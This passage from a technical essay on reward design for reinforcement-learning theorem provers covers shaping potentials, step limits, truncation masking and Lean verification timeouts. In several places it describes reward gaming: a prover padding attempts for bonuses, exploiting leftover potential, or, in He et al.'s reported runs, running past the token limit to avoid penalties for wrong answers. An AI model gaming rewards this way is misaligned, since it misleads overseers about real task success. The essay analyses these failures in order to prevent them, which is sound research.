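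A constructed example, which does not come from their experiments, shows what the penalty achieves. Let an attempt alternate between opening a subgoal and solving one for all 50 steps, without ever finishing. Repeated induction on a natural number might produce this pattern: each induction leaves a case for zero, which simplification may solve, and another inductive case to induct on again. Without discounting, the attempt's return is

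25 × (0.1 + 0.2) − 5 = +2.5.

At γ = 0.99, the bonuses add about 5.9 to the return and the penalty subtracts about 3.1, leaving about +2.9. The penalty is discounted more heavily because it comes at the end. The failed attempt has a positive return either way, while one in which every tactic errors has an undiscounted return of −10.

Still, the penalty prevents the worst outcome, in which a failed attempt outranks a proof. HOL4 proves "p and q implies p and q" in three tactics, one that opens two subgoals and two that solve them. If the last step earns only the reward for the proof, that attempt's undiscounted return is 0.1 + 0.2 + 5 = 5.3. Without the −5, the constructed failure would return 7.5. With it, no failed attempt can return more than 5, because no step earns a bonus above 0.2.

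The trained prover shows no sign of having exploited the bonuses heavily. It proved 132 of 268 test theorems, compared with 112 for three established automatic provers combined. On average, its proofs had five steps and took about 12 of the 50 available steps to find. But the paper's ablations compare search strategies and never remove the penalty or the bonuses, so they can't show how much either contributed. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues criticise TacticZero's hand-tuned rewards because such rewards can trap a prover in a locally optimal policy. They give general examples, not failures observed in TacticZero. In one example, a prover avoids penalties for errors by endlessly playing a tactic that cannot fail. This wouldn't work in TacticZero, which also gives a penalty of 0.1 for a tactic that has no effect.

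No potential can produce TacticZero's small rewards, although they resemble potential-based shaping. A tactic that errors leaves the state s unchanged, so with γ = 0.99 its shaping reward would be 0.99Φ(s) − Φ(s) = −0.01Φ(s). TacticZero gives such a tactic −0.1, so Φ(s) would have to be 10. Almost every state allows some tactic that errors, so Φ would have to be 10 almost everywhere. A successful tactic between two such states would then also earn −0.1, but TacticZero gives it +0.1 or +0.2. With γ = 1, a tactic that errors would have to earn 0, which already rules out the −0.1.

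### A fixed penalty and exact repayment

Under the zero rule, as Grześ notes, the last step neutralises whatever potential the attempt has gained or lost. A fixed penalty takes the same amount from every failed attempt. Here are three failed attempts at the sketch, with γ = 1 and a fixed penalty of 1:

| Gaps closed before failing | Leftover kept | Leftover kept, minus a fixed penalty of 1 | Exact repayment |
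|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −2/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

The fixed penalty makes all three returns negative, but the gap between the best and the worst failure is still 2/3. When a proof attempt is likely to fail, the prover's incentive to end it at a high potential is therefore unchanged.

At γ = 1, subtracting P from every failure affects preferences in the same way as adding P to the reward for a proof, because the two returns differ by P on every attempt. Either change makes gambling on a proof more attractive. In the example with two of three gaps closed and λ = 1, the prover stops if p is below (2/3)/(2 + P). This threshold is 0.33 without a penalty, 0.22 for P = 1 and about 0.10 for P = 5, and no finite penalty brings it to zero.

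With negative potentials, a fixed penalty adds to the penalty that a failed attempt already receives from its leftover potential. With P = 5, the failed split into five goals would return −9, and giving up at once would return −5. The split would then be worth trying when p exceeds 4/11, or about 0.36, compared with 2/3 before. The lower threshold is an improvement, but cancelling the leftover potential exactly would remove the threshold altogether.

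A penalty for failure also doesn't remove the bonuses in successful attempts. Suppose TacticZero's prover alternates between the two bonuses for 40 steps before playing the three-tactic proof. For a theorem with a reward of 5, the padded attempt has a discounted return of about 8.4, compared with about 5.2 for the direct proof. For a theorem with a reward of 15, both returns are about 15.0, because delaying the larger reward reduces its discounted value by about as much as the bonuses add. These are also constructed attempts, and the average of 12 steps suggests that the real prover rarely padded so much. But only discounting and the step budget limit the incentive. With potential differences and γ = 1, any gain from padding that raised the potential would be cancelled by the end of the attempt.

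The zero rule is also easier for the designer, because Φ determines the exact deduction whatever the length of the attempt. A fixed penalty has to be large enough to offset the bonuses a failed attempt could collect, so the designer has to reset it when the step budget or the bonus grows. At TacticZero's rates, a 100-step attempt that kept alternating could total 15 − 5 = +10 without discounting, twice the reward for an easier theorem.

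### Values that multiply

QEDCartographer avoids the problem by adding no progress rewards. It learns a value for each goal, equal to γ^k if the goal needs k more tactics, and multiplies the values of all open goals. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues give an example with γ = 0.9 in which induction leaves one goal that needs one tactic and another that needs five. The goals have values of 0.9 and about 0.59. Their product is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, which is the value of a proof that needs six more tactics.

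All values lie between 0 and 1, so opening an extra goal can't raise the product, and proving that goal later restores at most what was lost. A loop of trivial claims therefore earns nothing. If every tactic the system's tactic predictor proposes for a goal produces an error, training sets that goal's target value to 0. One goal with value 0 makes the product 0, even if the state's other four goals are easy. The share of goals closed would be high for the same state once the prover had closed those four.

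This makes the product a better guide than a goal count, provided the learned values are accurate. QEDCartographer proved 21.4% of the theorems in a large Coq test set, compared with 19.8% for the best earlier tool tested that used only supervised learning. This comparison isn't evidence about terminal rewards, and because neither system used TacticZero's bonuses, it is only weak evidence about how much harm those bonuses do.

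### Rewarding progress only in successful proofs

A designer can also withhold the progress reward from failures entirely. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* did this in its trial of a reward based on goal counts. Each tactic receives the score

max(0, 1 − goals after / goals before),

which is 0 if the number of goals stays the same or rises. A successful proof gets the reward for success plus a weighted progress reward. Attempt B would collect nothing for its two gaps, and a failed split would cost no more than any other failure.

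The progress reward can still distort the choice between proofs. In the five-tactic proof of the small theorem, where the goal count rises twice, the tactics score 0, 1/2, 0, 1/2 and 1. If training adds up the scores, this proof gets a bonus of 2, while a proof that closes the theorem in one tactic gets 1. With 1 for success, 0 for failure and a weight of 1, the totals are 3 and 2. A model that completes the longer proof 45% of the time and the shorter one 60% of the time would get a higher expected reward from attempting the longer one (0.45 × 3 = 1.35, against 0.60 × 2 = 1.2). If training averages the scores instead, the bonuses are 0.4 and 1, which favors the shorter proof.

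The ablation started from an existing prover, Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, and tested each version on the MiniF2F benchmark with 32 attempts per problem.

| Training reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.1% |
| Success or failure only | 68.4% |
| Plus goal-count progress | 67.2% |
| Plus a score for powerful automated tactics | 68.0% |
| Plus a score based on the number of tactics | 69.2% |

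The goal-count version did worst of the four trained models, but it trailed the plain reward by only 1.2 percentage points, or about three of the benchmark's 244 problems. The paper gives no error margins for these results, but it reports a margin of 0.5 points for another prover of the same size at the same number of attempts. Variation between training runs could add to that, so this trial isn't enough to show that the progress reward does harm.

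## Step limits: endings or interruptions

Attempt B closed two of the three gaps before the step limit stopped it. The zero rule subtracts B's 2/3, just as if the prover had given up, but ten more tactics might have closed the last gap. Whether training should count the attempt as a failure depends on what the limit is for.

### Termination and truncation

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) describes a standard interface between learning programs and the tasks they train on, which separates two ways for an episode to end. *Termination* happens when the learner reaches a state that ends the task, such as success or failure. *Truncation* happens when the program stops an episode after a set number of steps, even though it could have continued.

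No more reward is possible after termination, so the last state has value 0. Truncation stops an episode while more reward is still possible, so the learner *bootstraps* by adding its own estimate of the last state's value in place of the rewards it did not see. Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference with a race over a fixed number of laps. If the episode terminates after the last lap, a driver can cross the line heading for a crash, because nothing after the line counts. With truncation, the driver learns to finish in a state fit for another lap, which is slower but safer.

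A prover's step limit can be either a termination or a truncation. Suppose a competition allows exactly 50 tactics per theorem. An unfinished proof with no tactics left is then worthless, however promising its goals look, so reaching that state is a termination. The limit becomes a property of the state once the state includes the number of tactics left. If the designer instead wants proofs of any length, and stops attempts at 50 tactics only to keep hopeless ones from using too much compute, the limit is a truncation.

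TacticZero treats its step limit as an ending and gives a reward of −5 to an attempt that exceeds 50 steps. *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026) also treats the limit as an ending in its theoretical analysis, which compares a learned prover with the best possible prover under the same finite budget. If the error at each step is at most ε, the learned prover falls short of the best one by at most 2ε times its own average proof length, counting only the steps before the cutoff for attempts that run out of budget. An early mistake can therefore do a lot of harm, because it can lead to a dead end or a much longer proof.

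In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) train language models on mathematics problems with a token limit that is plainly an interruption. They start with at most 8,000 tokens per response and raise the limit later. In one comparison, a model trained at 8,000 tokens for 540 steps and then at 16,000 reached about 60% on the AIME 2024 competition problems. A model trained at 16,000 throughout reached the same score but needed about 100 more hours of training over 1,000 steps.

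### Showing the learner the clock

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard treatment of the two cases. If the limit is part of the task, the learner receives the remaining time as an input (*time-awareness*). If it is not, the learner bootstraps from the last state (*partial-episode bootstrapping*).

They compare the two in a small grid world with goals in two opposite corners, one giving a reward of 50 and the other 20. Each move gives a reward of −1, staying put gives 0, and an episode ends at a goal or after three steps. The starting cell is random, so the better goal is often out of reach. They train three Q-learning agents on this task with γ = 0.99.

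| Learner | Treatment of the limit | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Counts it as an ending but does not see the clock | Heads for the nearest goal, even without enough time to reach it |
| Time-aware | Counts it as an ending and sees the clock | Heads for the nearest goal if it has time, otherwise stays put |
| Partial-episode bootstrapping | Counts it as an interruption | Heads for the goal worth 50 |

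The time-aware policy is best for three-step episodes, and the bootstrapping policy is best without a limit. The standard learner mixes the two problems. A cell next to the better goal has value 49. For a cell further away, about one visit in three comes on the last step, where the learner records only the cost of the move. On the other two it bootstraps from the next cell. Its estimate is therefore

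v(s) = (2/3)(−1 + 0.99 v(next cell)) + (1/3)(−1).

Along a path to the better goal, this gives estimates of about 31 two steps away, 20 three steps away and 12 four steps away. The estimate of 12 is wrong with or without the limit. The correct value is 0 with the limit, because the goal can't be reached in time from four steps away, and about 45 without it.

A prover that receives only its current goals as input has no information about how many tactics it has left before the step limit. Suppose one gap remains in a proof, and a careful three-tactic argument closes it 90% of the time, while a single automated tactic closes it 30% of the time. With three tactics left, the careful argument is best and the state has a value of 0.9. With one left, only the automated tactic can succeed and the value is 0.3. The prover learns some average of these values, and it may start the careful argument with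 too few tactics left to finish it.

A language model that can see its whole attempt may be able to work out how close it is to the limit. Pardo and colleagues note that when the limit never varies, the elapsed time is enough, and the learner can measure that itself. If training raises the limit from one stage to the next, the model can no longer work this out unless the prompt states the current limit.

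On 19 simulated robot-control tasks, time-awareness improved the performance and stability of PPO, a common algorithm that learns value estimates alongside the policy. At γ = 1, which most of the worked examples here use, PPO often diverged without time-awareness.

Letting the learner see how much time is left also gives it a new way to exploit leftover potential. In one of the tasks, a simulated one-legged robot earned reward for moving forward, and the time-aware version learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. It would have fallen, but only after the episode ended. A prover that keeps its leftover potential could do the same with `exfalso`, the tactic that replaces any goal with "False". Using it with one tactic left would gain the same 0.8 as in the earlier example, and the damage to the proof would no longer matter. If the limit counts as an ending with potential zero,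 using `exfalso` this way gains nothing.

### Bootstrapping from a shaped value

A *critic* is a learned estimate of the value function. A critic that trains on shaped rewards learns shaped values, and when every true ending has potential zero these are

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s).

Attempt B started at potential 0, and the limit stopped it in a state with Φ(s_N) = 2/3. If the model could continue and would complete the proof from there half the time, then V(s_N) = 1/2. With γ = 1, the shaped value is 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6. It is negative because continuing would add an expected kernel reward of 1/2 but lose the 2/3 that B has already received from shaping.

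The program has two decisions to make at the limit: whether to keep the last potential, and whether to add the critic's estimate.

| Last potential | Bootstrap with V′? | Shaped rewards + estimate | Total | Correct for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Yes | 2/3 − 1/6 | 1/2 | An interruption |
| Set to zero | No | 0 + 0 | 0 | An ending |
| Set to zero | Yes | 0 − 1/6 | −1/6 | Neither |
| Kept | No | 2/3 + 0 | 2/3 | Neither |

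Without shaping, an interrupted attempt B would be worth 0 + V(s_N) = 1/2, and an attempt that ended there would be worth 0. The two correct rows reproduce these numbers. For any γ, keeping the potential and bootstrapping gives

```text
G + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) + γ^N [V(s_N) − Φ(s_N)]
  = G + γ^N V(s_N) − Φ(s₀)
```

The critic's estimate at an interruption already subtracts the last state's potential, so that potential cancels and only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is harmless because it does not depend on the agent's actions. Shaping therefore does not require a potential of zero at an interruption.

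Setting the potential to zero at a step limit and then bootstrapping with V′ subtracts the potential twice. Attempt B then totals −1/6, less than attempt C, which closed no gaps and would total 0 if it ended for good. The error is easy to make because zeroing the potential is correct when an attempt ends, and bootstrapping is correct when a step limit interrupts it. Choosing a better potential does not fix the error. If Φ matched V exactly, every interrupted attempt would total 0, the same as a failure.

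Keeping the potential without bootstrapping produces the leftover of 2/3. If the step limit is treated as an interruption, this amounts to using Φ(s_N) as the estimate of V(s_N), which would be right if the potential equalled the model's chance of finishing. Here the potential overstates that chance by 1/6. The share of gaps closed is rarely a good estimate of the chance of finishing, since the last gap may be the hard one.

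In code, one test has to control both decisions:

```python
if terminated:                 # proof accepted, attempt failed, task budget spent
    next_potential, next_value = 0.0, 0.0
else:                          # includes a cut that only saves compute
    next_potential, next_value = phi(next_state), shaped_critic(next_state)

target = (reward + gamma * next_potential - phi(state)
          + gamma * next_value)
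```

If the critic instead estimates the original value V, the program must set the potential to 0 at an interruption. That gives 0 + 1/2, which is again correct, while keeping the potential would give 2/3 + 1/2 = 7/6. If the state includes the number of tactics left, a spent budget needs no special treatment, provided that the potential and the value are both 0 when that number reaches 0.

These totals assume an accurate critic. An untrained critic that returns 0 everywhere would give attempt B a total of 2/3, so the leftover is present at the start of training and disappears only as the critic improves. Pardo and colleagues warn that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions. They suggest varying the starting states when short episodes keep a learner from reaching much of the task. For a prover, that could mean starting some attempts from half-finished proofs.

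In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots, resetting each one when it fell or after 20 seconds. Their critic could predict falls but not timeouts, because its inputs did not include the time. Bootstrapping at timeouts reduced the critic's error and raised the total reward by roughly 10% to 20%. Popular software of the time did not distinguish timeouts from other resets.

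### One proof state, several potentials

If the limit is an ending, a proof state with two gaps closed has potential 2/3 when attempt A passes through it, and 0 when the budget runs out there in attempt B. Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 extension of the 1999 theorem covers such cases by letting the potential depend on the time step t as well:

F = γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t).

In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) interpret Grześ's zero rule as a potential of this kind that drops to 0 at the last step, whenever that comes. According to Bahrpeyma, the guarantee then applies to a process whose states include whatever the potential depends on. With a fixed budget, the states must include the step number, which a time-aware prover already has. If the model chooses when to end an attempt, a marker for "stopped" is enough.

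Time-dependent potentials also let a designer spread out the repayment. With a budget of 10 tactics, let the potential be (1 − t/10) times the share of gaps closed. It reaches 0 by itself when the budget runs out. Suppose attempt B closes its first gap on step 2 and its second on step 4:

| Steps | Shaping reward, γ = 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 (closes a gap) | +0.27 |
| 3 | −0.03 |
| 4 (closes a gap) | +0.17 |
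| 5 to 10 | −0.07 each, −0.40 together |
| Total | 0 |

With the ordinary zero rule, the last step alone would receive −2/3. The fading potential has the same total effect, and closing a gap early brings more reward at first than closing one late. An attempt that ends before the budget runs out still needs a potential of zero on its last step.

The cancellation works only if the program uses the same potential for a state when the prover arrives as when it leaves. Bahrpeyma describes how this can fail when a program stores old steps and trains on them again. Suppose a state's potential was 1/3 when the prover visited it and has since changed to 1/2. If the program updates the arrival term but not the departure term, the attempt's total reward includes a leftover 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 that depends on the prover's choice of route. Updating both terms avoids this, although the learner's reward then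 changes slightly each time the potential does.

The correction that deducts all of an attempt's bonuses on its last step needs even more potentials for one proof state. Written as a potential, it gives the last state −U₀/γ^N, where U₀ is the discounted sum of the attempt's bonuses. For example, at γ = 1, if two attempts end in the same proof state after bonuses totaling 0.7 and 0.3, that state needs a potential of −0.7 in the first attempt and −0.3 in the second to cancel them.

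Forbes, Gupta and colleagues tested this in a grid world where the learner has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. A bonus rewarded visits to unfamiliar states. They tried three settings. In the one where the bonus most often changed the best policy, the results were:

| Reward | Steps of training to converge | Average episode length at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | Did not converge | 635 |
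| Bonus, never repaid | 6.07 million | 62 |
| Bonus, repaid on the last step | Did not converge | 635 |
| Bonus minus its running average, repaid on the last step | 1.26 million | 51 |

The plain correction preserves the best policy, but training with it went no better than training with no bonus. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because a large deduction at the end of every episode can teach the learner that late states are bad. In tasks that require exploration, those are often the states it should reach. Subtracting the average bonus makes the expected deduction zero.

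The problem is worse in long episodes. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested both forms of this deduction, along with related corrections, on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a long video game with very rare rewards. None of them did better than the uncorrected bonus. This result is a reason for caution about any large deduction at the end, but the problem should be milder for a potential. If the potential is the share of gaps closed, the last step never has to deduct more than 1, however long the attempt. Accumulated bonuses have no such limit, and discounting increases the deduction needed to cancel them. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 0.5 a hundred steps later takes a deduction of about 1.37.

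### Provers without a critic

Many language-model provers have no critic. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025), for example, uses group-relative training with 32 proofs of each theorem and at most 8,192 tokens per proof. Such a prover avoids the leakage in the grid world because it learns from complete returns rather than estimates of later states. But it has no V′(s_N) to add when the limit cuts off a proof, so it cannot treat the interruption correctly.

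The program can score the cut proof as a failure, or *mask* it, which means that training does not adjust the model on that attempt. Masking comes in two versions. He and colleagues tested one in which the masked attempts still count towards the group's mean and standard deviation, and one in which they do not. With the kernel reward alone, the three attempts at the sketch would have these advantages:

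| Attempt | B scored as a failure | B masked but in the statistics | B masked and out of the statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, accepted | +1.41 | +1.41 | +1 |
| B, cut off by the limit | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| C, failed within the limit | −0.71 | −0.71 | −1 |

With masking, training neither discourages nor encourages B's two correct sub-proofs, because no reward from the attempt reaches the model. For the same reason, B's last potential has no effect on training.

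The larger difference is in what the model learns about finishing. He and colleagues write the success rate on a problem as p × q, where p is the chance of finishing within the limit and q is the chance that a finished response is correct. Training can raise either factor. Let ∇p and ∇q be the directions in which the model's parameters should move to raise p and q. For large groups, and leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the average update is:

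```text
scored as failures:                 p∇q + q∇p
masked but in the statistics:       p∇q + (1 − p) q∇p
masked and out of the statistics:   p∇q
```

Scoring attempts cut off at the limit as failures trains the model both to finish and to be right, whereas masking them out of the statistics removes all pressure to finish. A model that finishes 60% of its proofs and gets half of those right succeeds 30% of the time. If it finishes only 20% and gets 80% of those right, it succeeds 16% of the time, but this kind of masking favours the change because it counts only finished proofs. The model can then avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by running past the limit, which a prover could do by stating and proving trivial claims until it ran out of tokens.

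He et al. observed the pattern when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model at the 8,000-token limit. When they masked truncated responses out of the statistics, accuracy on finished responses rose, but so did the share of truncated responses, and overall accuracy fell. They call this a form of reward hacking. Leaving the masked responses in the statistics gave results in between, as the formula suggests.

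In a related run that scored truncated responses as failures, about 40% of responses were too long at first. Over the first 100 steps, overall accuracy rose but accuracy on finished responses dropped sharply, because the model was mainly learning to be brief. The quality of finished responses improved only later.

### What happens to long proofs

Suppose a theorem has two possible approaches. The short one always finishes within the step limit and succeeds 10% of the time. The long one exceeds the limit in 80% of attempts and succeeds in 40% of the rest, so its overall success rate is 8%. Scoring the cut-off attempts as failures favours the short approach, which is right if the limit is an ending. Masking them out of the statistics favours the long approach, by 40% to 10%. That is right if the limit is an interruption and the cut-off attempts would also succeed 40% of the time with more steps.

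However, attempts that run over the limit may be worse than those that finish, in which case 40% is too optimistic. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common techniques for training reasoning models, found that this depends on the limit. Masking helped substantially at 8,000 tokens, but at 20,000 it helped little and made responses longer, and the masked samples were mostly unproductive. A model that has no answer after 20,000 tokens is often stuck, whereas at 8,000 it may just need more tokens.

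Other experiments do not fit this pattern neatly. *DAPO* (2025), on an open training system from ByteDance and its partners, reports that masking raised a model's AIME 2024 score from 30 to 36 with a limit of 20,480 tokens. He and colleagues trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens and found that every version scored about the same when the trained models could write up to 32,000. The version without masking used fewer tokens, so they dropped masking. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that masking helped stabilise training, but that the model did better without it in the last stage of mathematics training. All four benchmark scores were 0.3 to 3.0 points higher without masking, at output limits of both 32,000 and 64,000 tokens.

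Counting truncated responses as failures therefore does not seem to do lasting harm to long reasoning if training later raises the limit. In He and colleagues' runs, the first stage cut the average response from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 at similar accuracy, and both length and accuracy rose after the limit was raised. But these models trained on problems with checkable final answers, not on Lean proofs. A formal proof may have less to trim, because the kernel accepts it only if every step is present. And if every proof of a theorem exceeds the limit, all attempts in the group are either counted as failures or dropped, and the model learns nothing from them under either method.

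A softer penalty increases gradually as a response nears the limit. *DAPO* applies no penalty up to 16,384 tokens, then raises it linearly from 0 to 1 over the next 4,096, so a response of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5. Adding this penalty on top of masking and one other change raised the score from 38 to 41. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025), a Lean prover, also uses an over-length penalty, with a buffer of about 4,000 tokens and a penalty factor of 1. If its penalty grows in the same way and an accepted proof earns 1, a correct proof that ends right at the limit gets a total reward of 0. This is appropriate when the token budget is part of the task, but if the limit exists only to save compute, the penalty discourages proofs that the designer wants.

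A program can also interrupt the model by inserting a phrase saying that time is up. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) does this at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, after which the model has to give its final answer. Replacing these interruptions with a length penalty brought no improvement in a 16,000 GPU-hour comparison. The method has an obvious weakness for provers, because a model can often guess a numerical answer from unfinished reasoning, but a prover still has to write the whole formal proof.

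How much the choice matters depends on how many attempts the limit cuts off. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares group-relative training with fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers, under a limit of 4,352 tokens. The group-trained models wrote longer responses, and on the main test the limit cut off 1.3% to 10.3% of them, compared with at most 3.3% for the fine-tuned models. Group-relative training still came out ahead by 6.0 to 7.8 percentage points under the paper's worst-case assumption, which counts all its cut responses as wrong and all those of the fine-tuned models as right. On problems unlike the training data, the limit cut off 20% to 55% of the group-trained models' responses, so the comparison there supports no conclusion.

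## Compute timeouts, and a Lean prover that scores them as zero

A step limit restricts how much the model may write, while a compute timeout restricts how long the proof assistant may spend checking it. A short, correct proof can take minutes to check, for example because one of its tactics starts a large search. If the check times out, the kernel reward is 0 even though the proof is correct.

### A slow tactic and a slow proof

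When a prover applies one tactic at a time, a timeout usually ends only that tactic. TacticZero (Wu et al.), for instance, allows each tactic 0.1 seconds. With potential-based shaping and γ = 1, a tactic that times out would earn no shaping reward, and the attempt would continue.

A program that wrongly treats this timeout as an ending sets the next potential to zero, then continues from the same state. Suppose attempt A has closed two of its three gaps, so Φ = 2/3, and two slow tactics time out before a third closes the last gap. Each timeout adds 0 − 2/3 = −2/3 to the return. Later steps don't recover this loss, because the next step subtracts 2/3 again. The accepted proof has a return of 1 − 4/3 = −1/3, which is less than attempt C gets for proving nothing.

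*Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) describes a prover for Tamarin, a tool that analyses security protocols. The prover's reward penalises slow steps directly. Every step carries a penalty of 1, and most steps also carry a penalty that grows with the seconds they take, up to a cap. If a step exceeds its time limit, the program retries it with a longer limit. A step that succeeds on the retry gets a fixed extra penalty, and the program permanently excludes a step that fails again. Nothing cancels these penalties later, so they are not shaping, and they change the task to finding proofs that are both short and quick to run.

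Unlike a step limit, a timeout on the whole check comes after the model has finished writing. The attempt is over, so the last potential should be zero, and there is nothing to bootstrap because the model will choose no more tactics. The only unknown is the verdict, not how well the model would have continued.

If Lean checks the proof only once it is complete, a timeout may also leave the program without the intermediate proof states. The program then can't compute their potentials, so it may set every shaping reward of the attempt to 0. This is correct if Φ(s₀) = 0. But if Φ is minus the number of open goals, then Φ(s₀) = −1, and at γ = 1 all other failed attempts have a shaping total of 1 under the zero rule. The attempt that timed out would have a total of 0, which accidentally penalizes it by 1. Giving it a single shaping reward of −Φ(s₀) removes the penalty.

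Checking a whole program does not always end the attempt. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), agents submit a program, read the verifier's response and revise. Each check is limited to 30 seconds for one verifier and 90 for another, and the agent sees a timeout as a failure to verify, not as an error. The agent can then try again, so the potential should stay in place, as it does after a slow tactic.

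### Seconds and heartbeats

Most of these limits are in *wall-clock time*, the actual seconds elapsed. Lean's heartbeat limit counts memory allocations instead, so a slower computer takes longer to reach it but does so at about the same point in the proof.

Users set the limit with the option `maxHeartbeats`. The default is 200,000, and 0 means no limit. Lean's internal count is 1,000 times the number users see, according to its programming documentation, so the default allows 200 million small memory allocations.

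The limit applies to a whole command, and a theorem and its proof together are one command. The same tactic on the same goal can therefore succeed early in a proof and fail later, once other tactics have used up most of the allowance. If the state contains only the open goals, it doesn't determine whether a tactic will time out, even under this limit. It does if it also includes the remaining heartbeats. Kim and Yun's state, the text of the proof so far, already determines the remaining heartbeats, at least for a fixed version of Lean.

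The option works poorly for limiting single tactics. In a discussion among Lean users and developers, Yang, Morrison and Carneiro (2023) looked for a Lean 4 replacement for a Lean 3 tactic that had done this. Carneiro answered that there was none, and that exceeding the heartbeat limit caused a low-level failure that a program could not catch reliably.

The count is not perfectly reproducible either. Lean keeps a separate count for each thread. In another discussion, on how to measure the count, Miller warned that the reading could be unreliable if some of the work happens on a different thread (Miller and Brasca, 2023). According to Lean's documentation, the count is also only approximate when Lean reuses results from an earlier run, which training systems tend to do to save time.

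These variations seem to be small in practice. *Compile-Gated Lean Proof Refactoring with Enterprise Agent Practices* (2026) presents a system that rewrites proofs so that they are shorter or take less compute. The system turns off parallel processing before reading the heartbeat counter, and it treats a reduction of 3 heartbeats as real because that exceeds the spread between repeated readings. Such a spread would change the verdict only for a proof very close to a limit of 200,000 heartbeats.

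A heartbeat limit cannot fully replace a limit in seconds, because a computation that allocates little memory can run for a long time on few heartbeats. Lean has a function that lets programmers add heartbeats for such code. A training system that must never hang therefore needs both limits. If the heartbeat limit is tighter, the time limit seldom affects the reward.

### When a limit in seconds biases training

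The time Lean takes to check a proof depends on the proof, the processor, what else is running, and whether Lean has already loaded the library. The last three are not part of the proof state. Under a 15-second limit, a proof that takes 12 seconds to check on an idle machine and 18 on a busy one earns 1 or 0 depending on how busy the machine is.

If all valid proofs were equally likely to time out, timeouts would slow learning without changing its direction. Suppose one approach to a theorem gives a valid proof 30% of the time and a second approach does so 40% of the time. If one in ten valid proofs timed out at random, the average rewards would be 0.27 and 0.36, and the second approach would still be better.

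The bias appears when slow proofs time out more often. Suppose proofs from the first approach always check within 5 seconds, while proofs from the second take 12 seconds on an idle machine and 18 on a busy one, where they time out. If the machine is busy half the time, the second approach's expected reward is 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20, while the first's is still 0.30. Training then favors the first approach, even though it produces fewer valid proofs. On an idle machine, it would favor the second. A limit in heartbeats could also exclude the slower proofs, but it would do so consistently, so the designer could treat it as part of the task.

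Random timeouts also make group-relative training noisier. For example, a group of four attempts at a theorem might contain two copies of the same valid proof and two wrong attempts. If Lean accepts both copies, each has an advantage of +1. If one copy times out, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the accepted copy has an advantage of +1.73 and the identical copy that timed out has −0.58. The total advantage for this proof falls from 2 to 1.15. A cache that returns the stored verdict for identical submissions within a training step, like the one in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, prevents this particular inconsistency.

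In real training runs, many of the proofs that time out are correct. Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, examined 24,576 attempts by an 8-billion-parameter Lean prover. The check timed out on 870 of them (3.5%). When they reran these with a 600-second limit, 797 received a verdict and 463 of those (58.1%) were valid, compared with 63.9% of the attempts that had received a verdict the first time. A timeout was therefore only weak evidence that a proof was wrong, yet the kernel reward treated it as a failure.

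They also measured the effect on training. Starting from the same model, they trained once with a limit of 60 seconds per proof and once with 13 seconds. In a third condition, they stopped waiting for Lean after about 90 seconds per batch of 1,024 proofs. Lean had returned verdicts for about 43% of the proofs by then, and a pair of language models predicted the remaining verdicts. The final test used all 488 miniF2F problems and allowed 180 seconds per proof.

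| Reward during training | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 32 attempts | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53.8% | 72.8% | |
| Lean, 60-second limit | 62.4% | 71.3% | 1,050 s |
| Lean, 13-second limit | 59.8% | 69.7% | 720 s |
| Lean and predicted verdicts | 62.2% | 72.4% | 720 s |

Shortening the limit lowered the score by 2.6 percentage points with one attempt and 1.6 with 32. Each row is a single training run, so some of the drop may be chance, but repeated tests of the same model differed by only about 0.6 points with one attempt. The final test allowed 180 seconds, so the short training limit was a way to save compute and not part of the task.

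Predicting the missing verdict resembles bootstrapping, because an estimate replaces an unobserved reward, so both depend on the quality of the estimate. The predictor accepted 80.1% of the valid proofs that had timed out, but the share of invalid proofs it accepted rose from 17.8% at step 25 to 28.9% at step 250. A much weaker predictor accepted 99.6% of invalid proofs by step 250. After one pass through the training data, a prover trained with this weaker predictor solved 48.4% of the problems with one attempt, fewer than before training.

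A shorter limit doesn't always save time. It did for Milikic and colleagues, because checking took 420 of the 1,050 seconds in each step. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, checks run while the model is still generating other attempts, and lowering the limit does not shorten a step.

### A score for every tactic

Kim and Yun train a prover under a 15-second limit on the whole check, and their treatment of timeouts interacts with an unusually detailed reward. Lean checks each complete proof, reports which tactics contain errors, and thereby supplies a score for every tactic:

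- 1 for each tactic in an accepted proof
- −0.05 for each tactic before the first error in a rejected proof
- −0.1 for the first tactic with an error and every tactic after it

The last rule is *first-error propagation*. A language model writes from left to right, so everything after a mistake builds on an invalid beginning, even if Lean reports no error in a later line itself.

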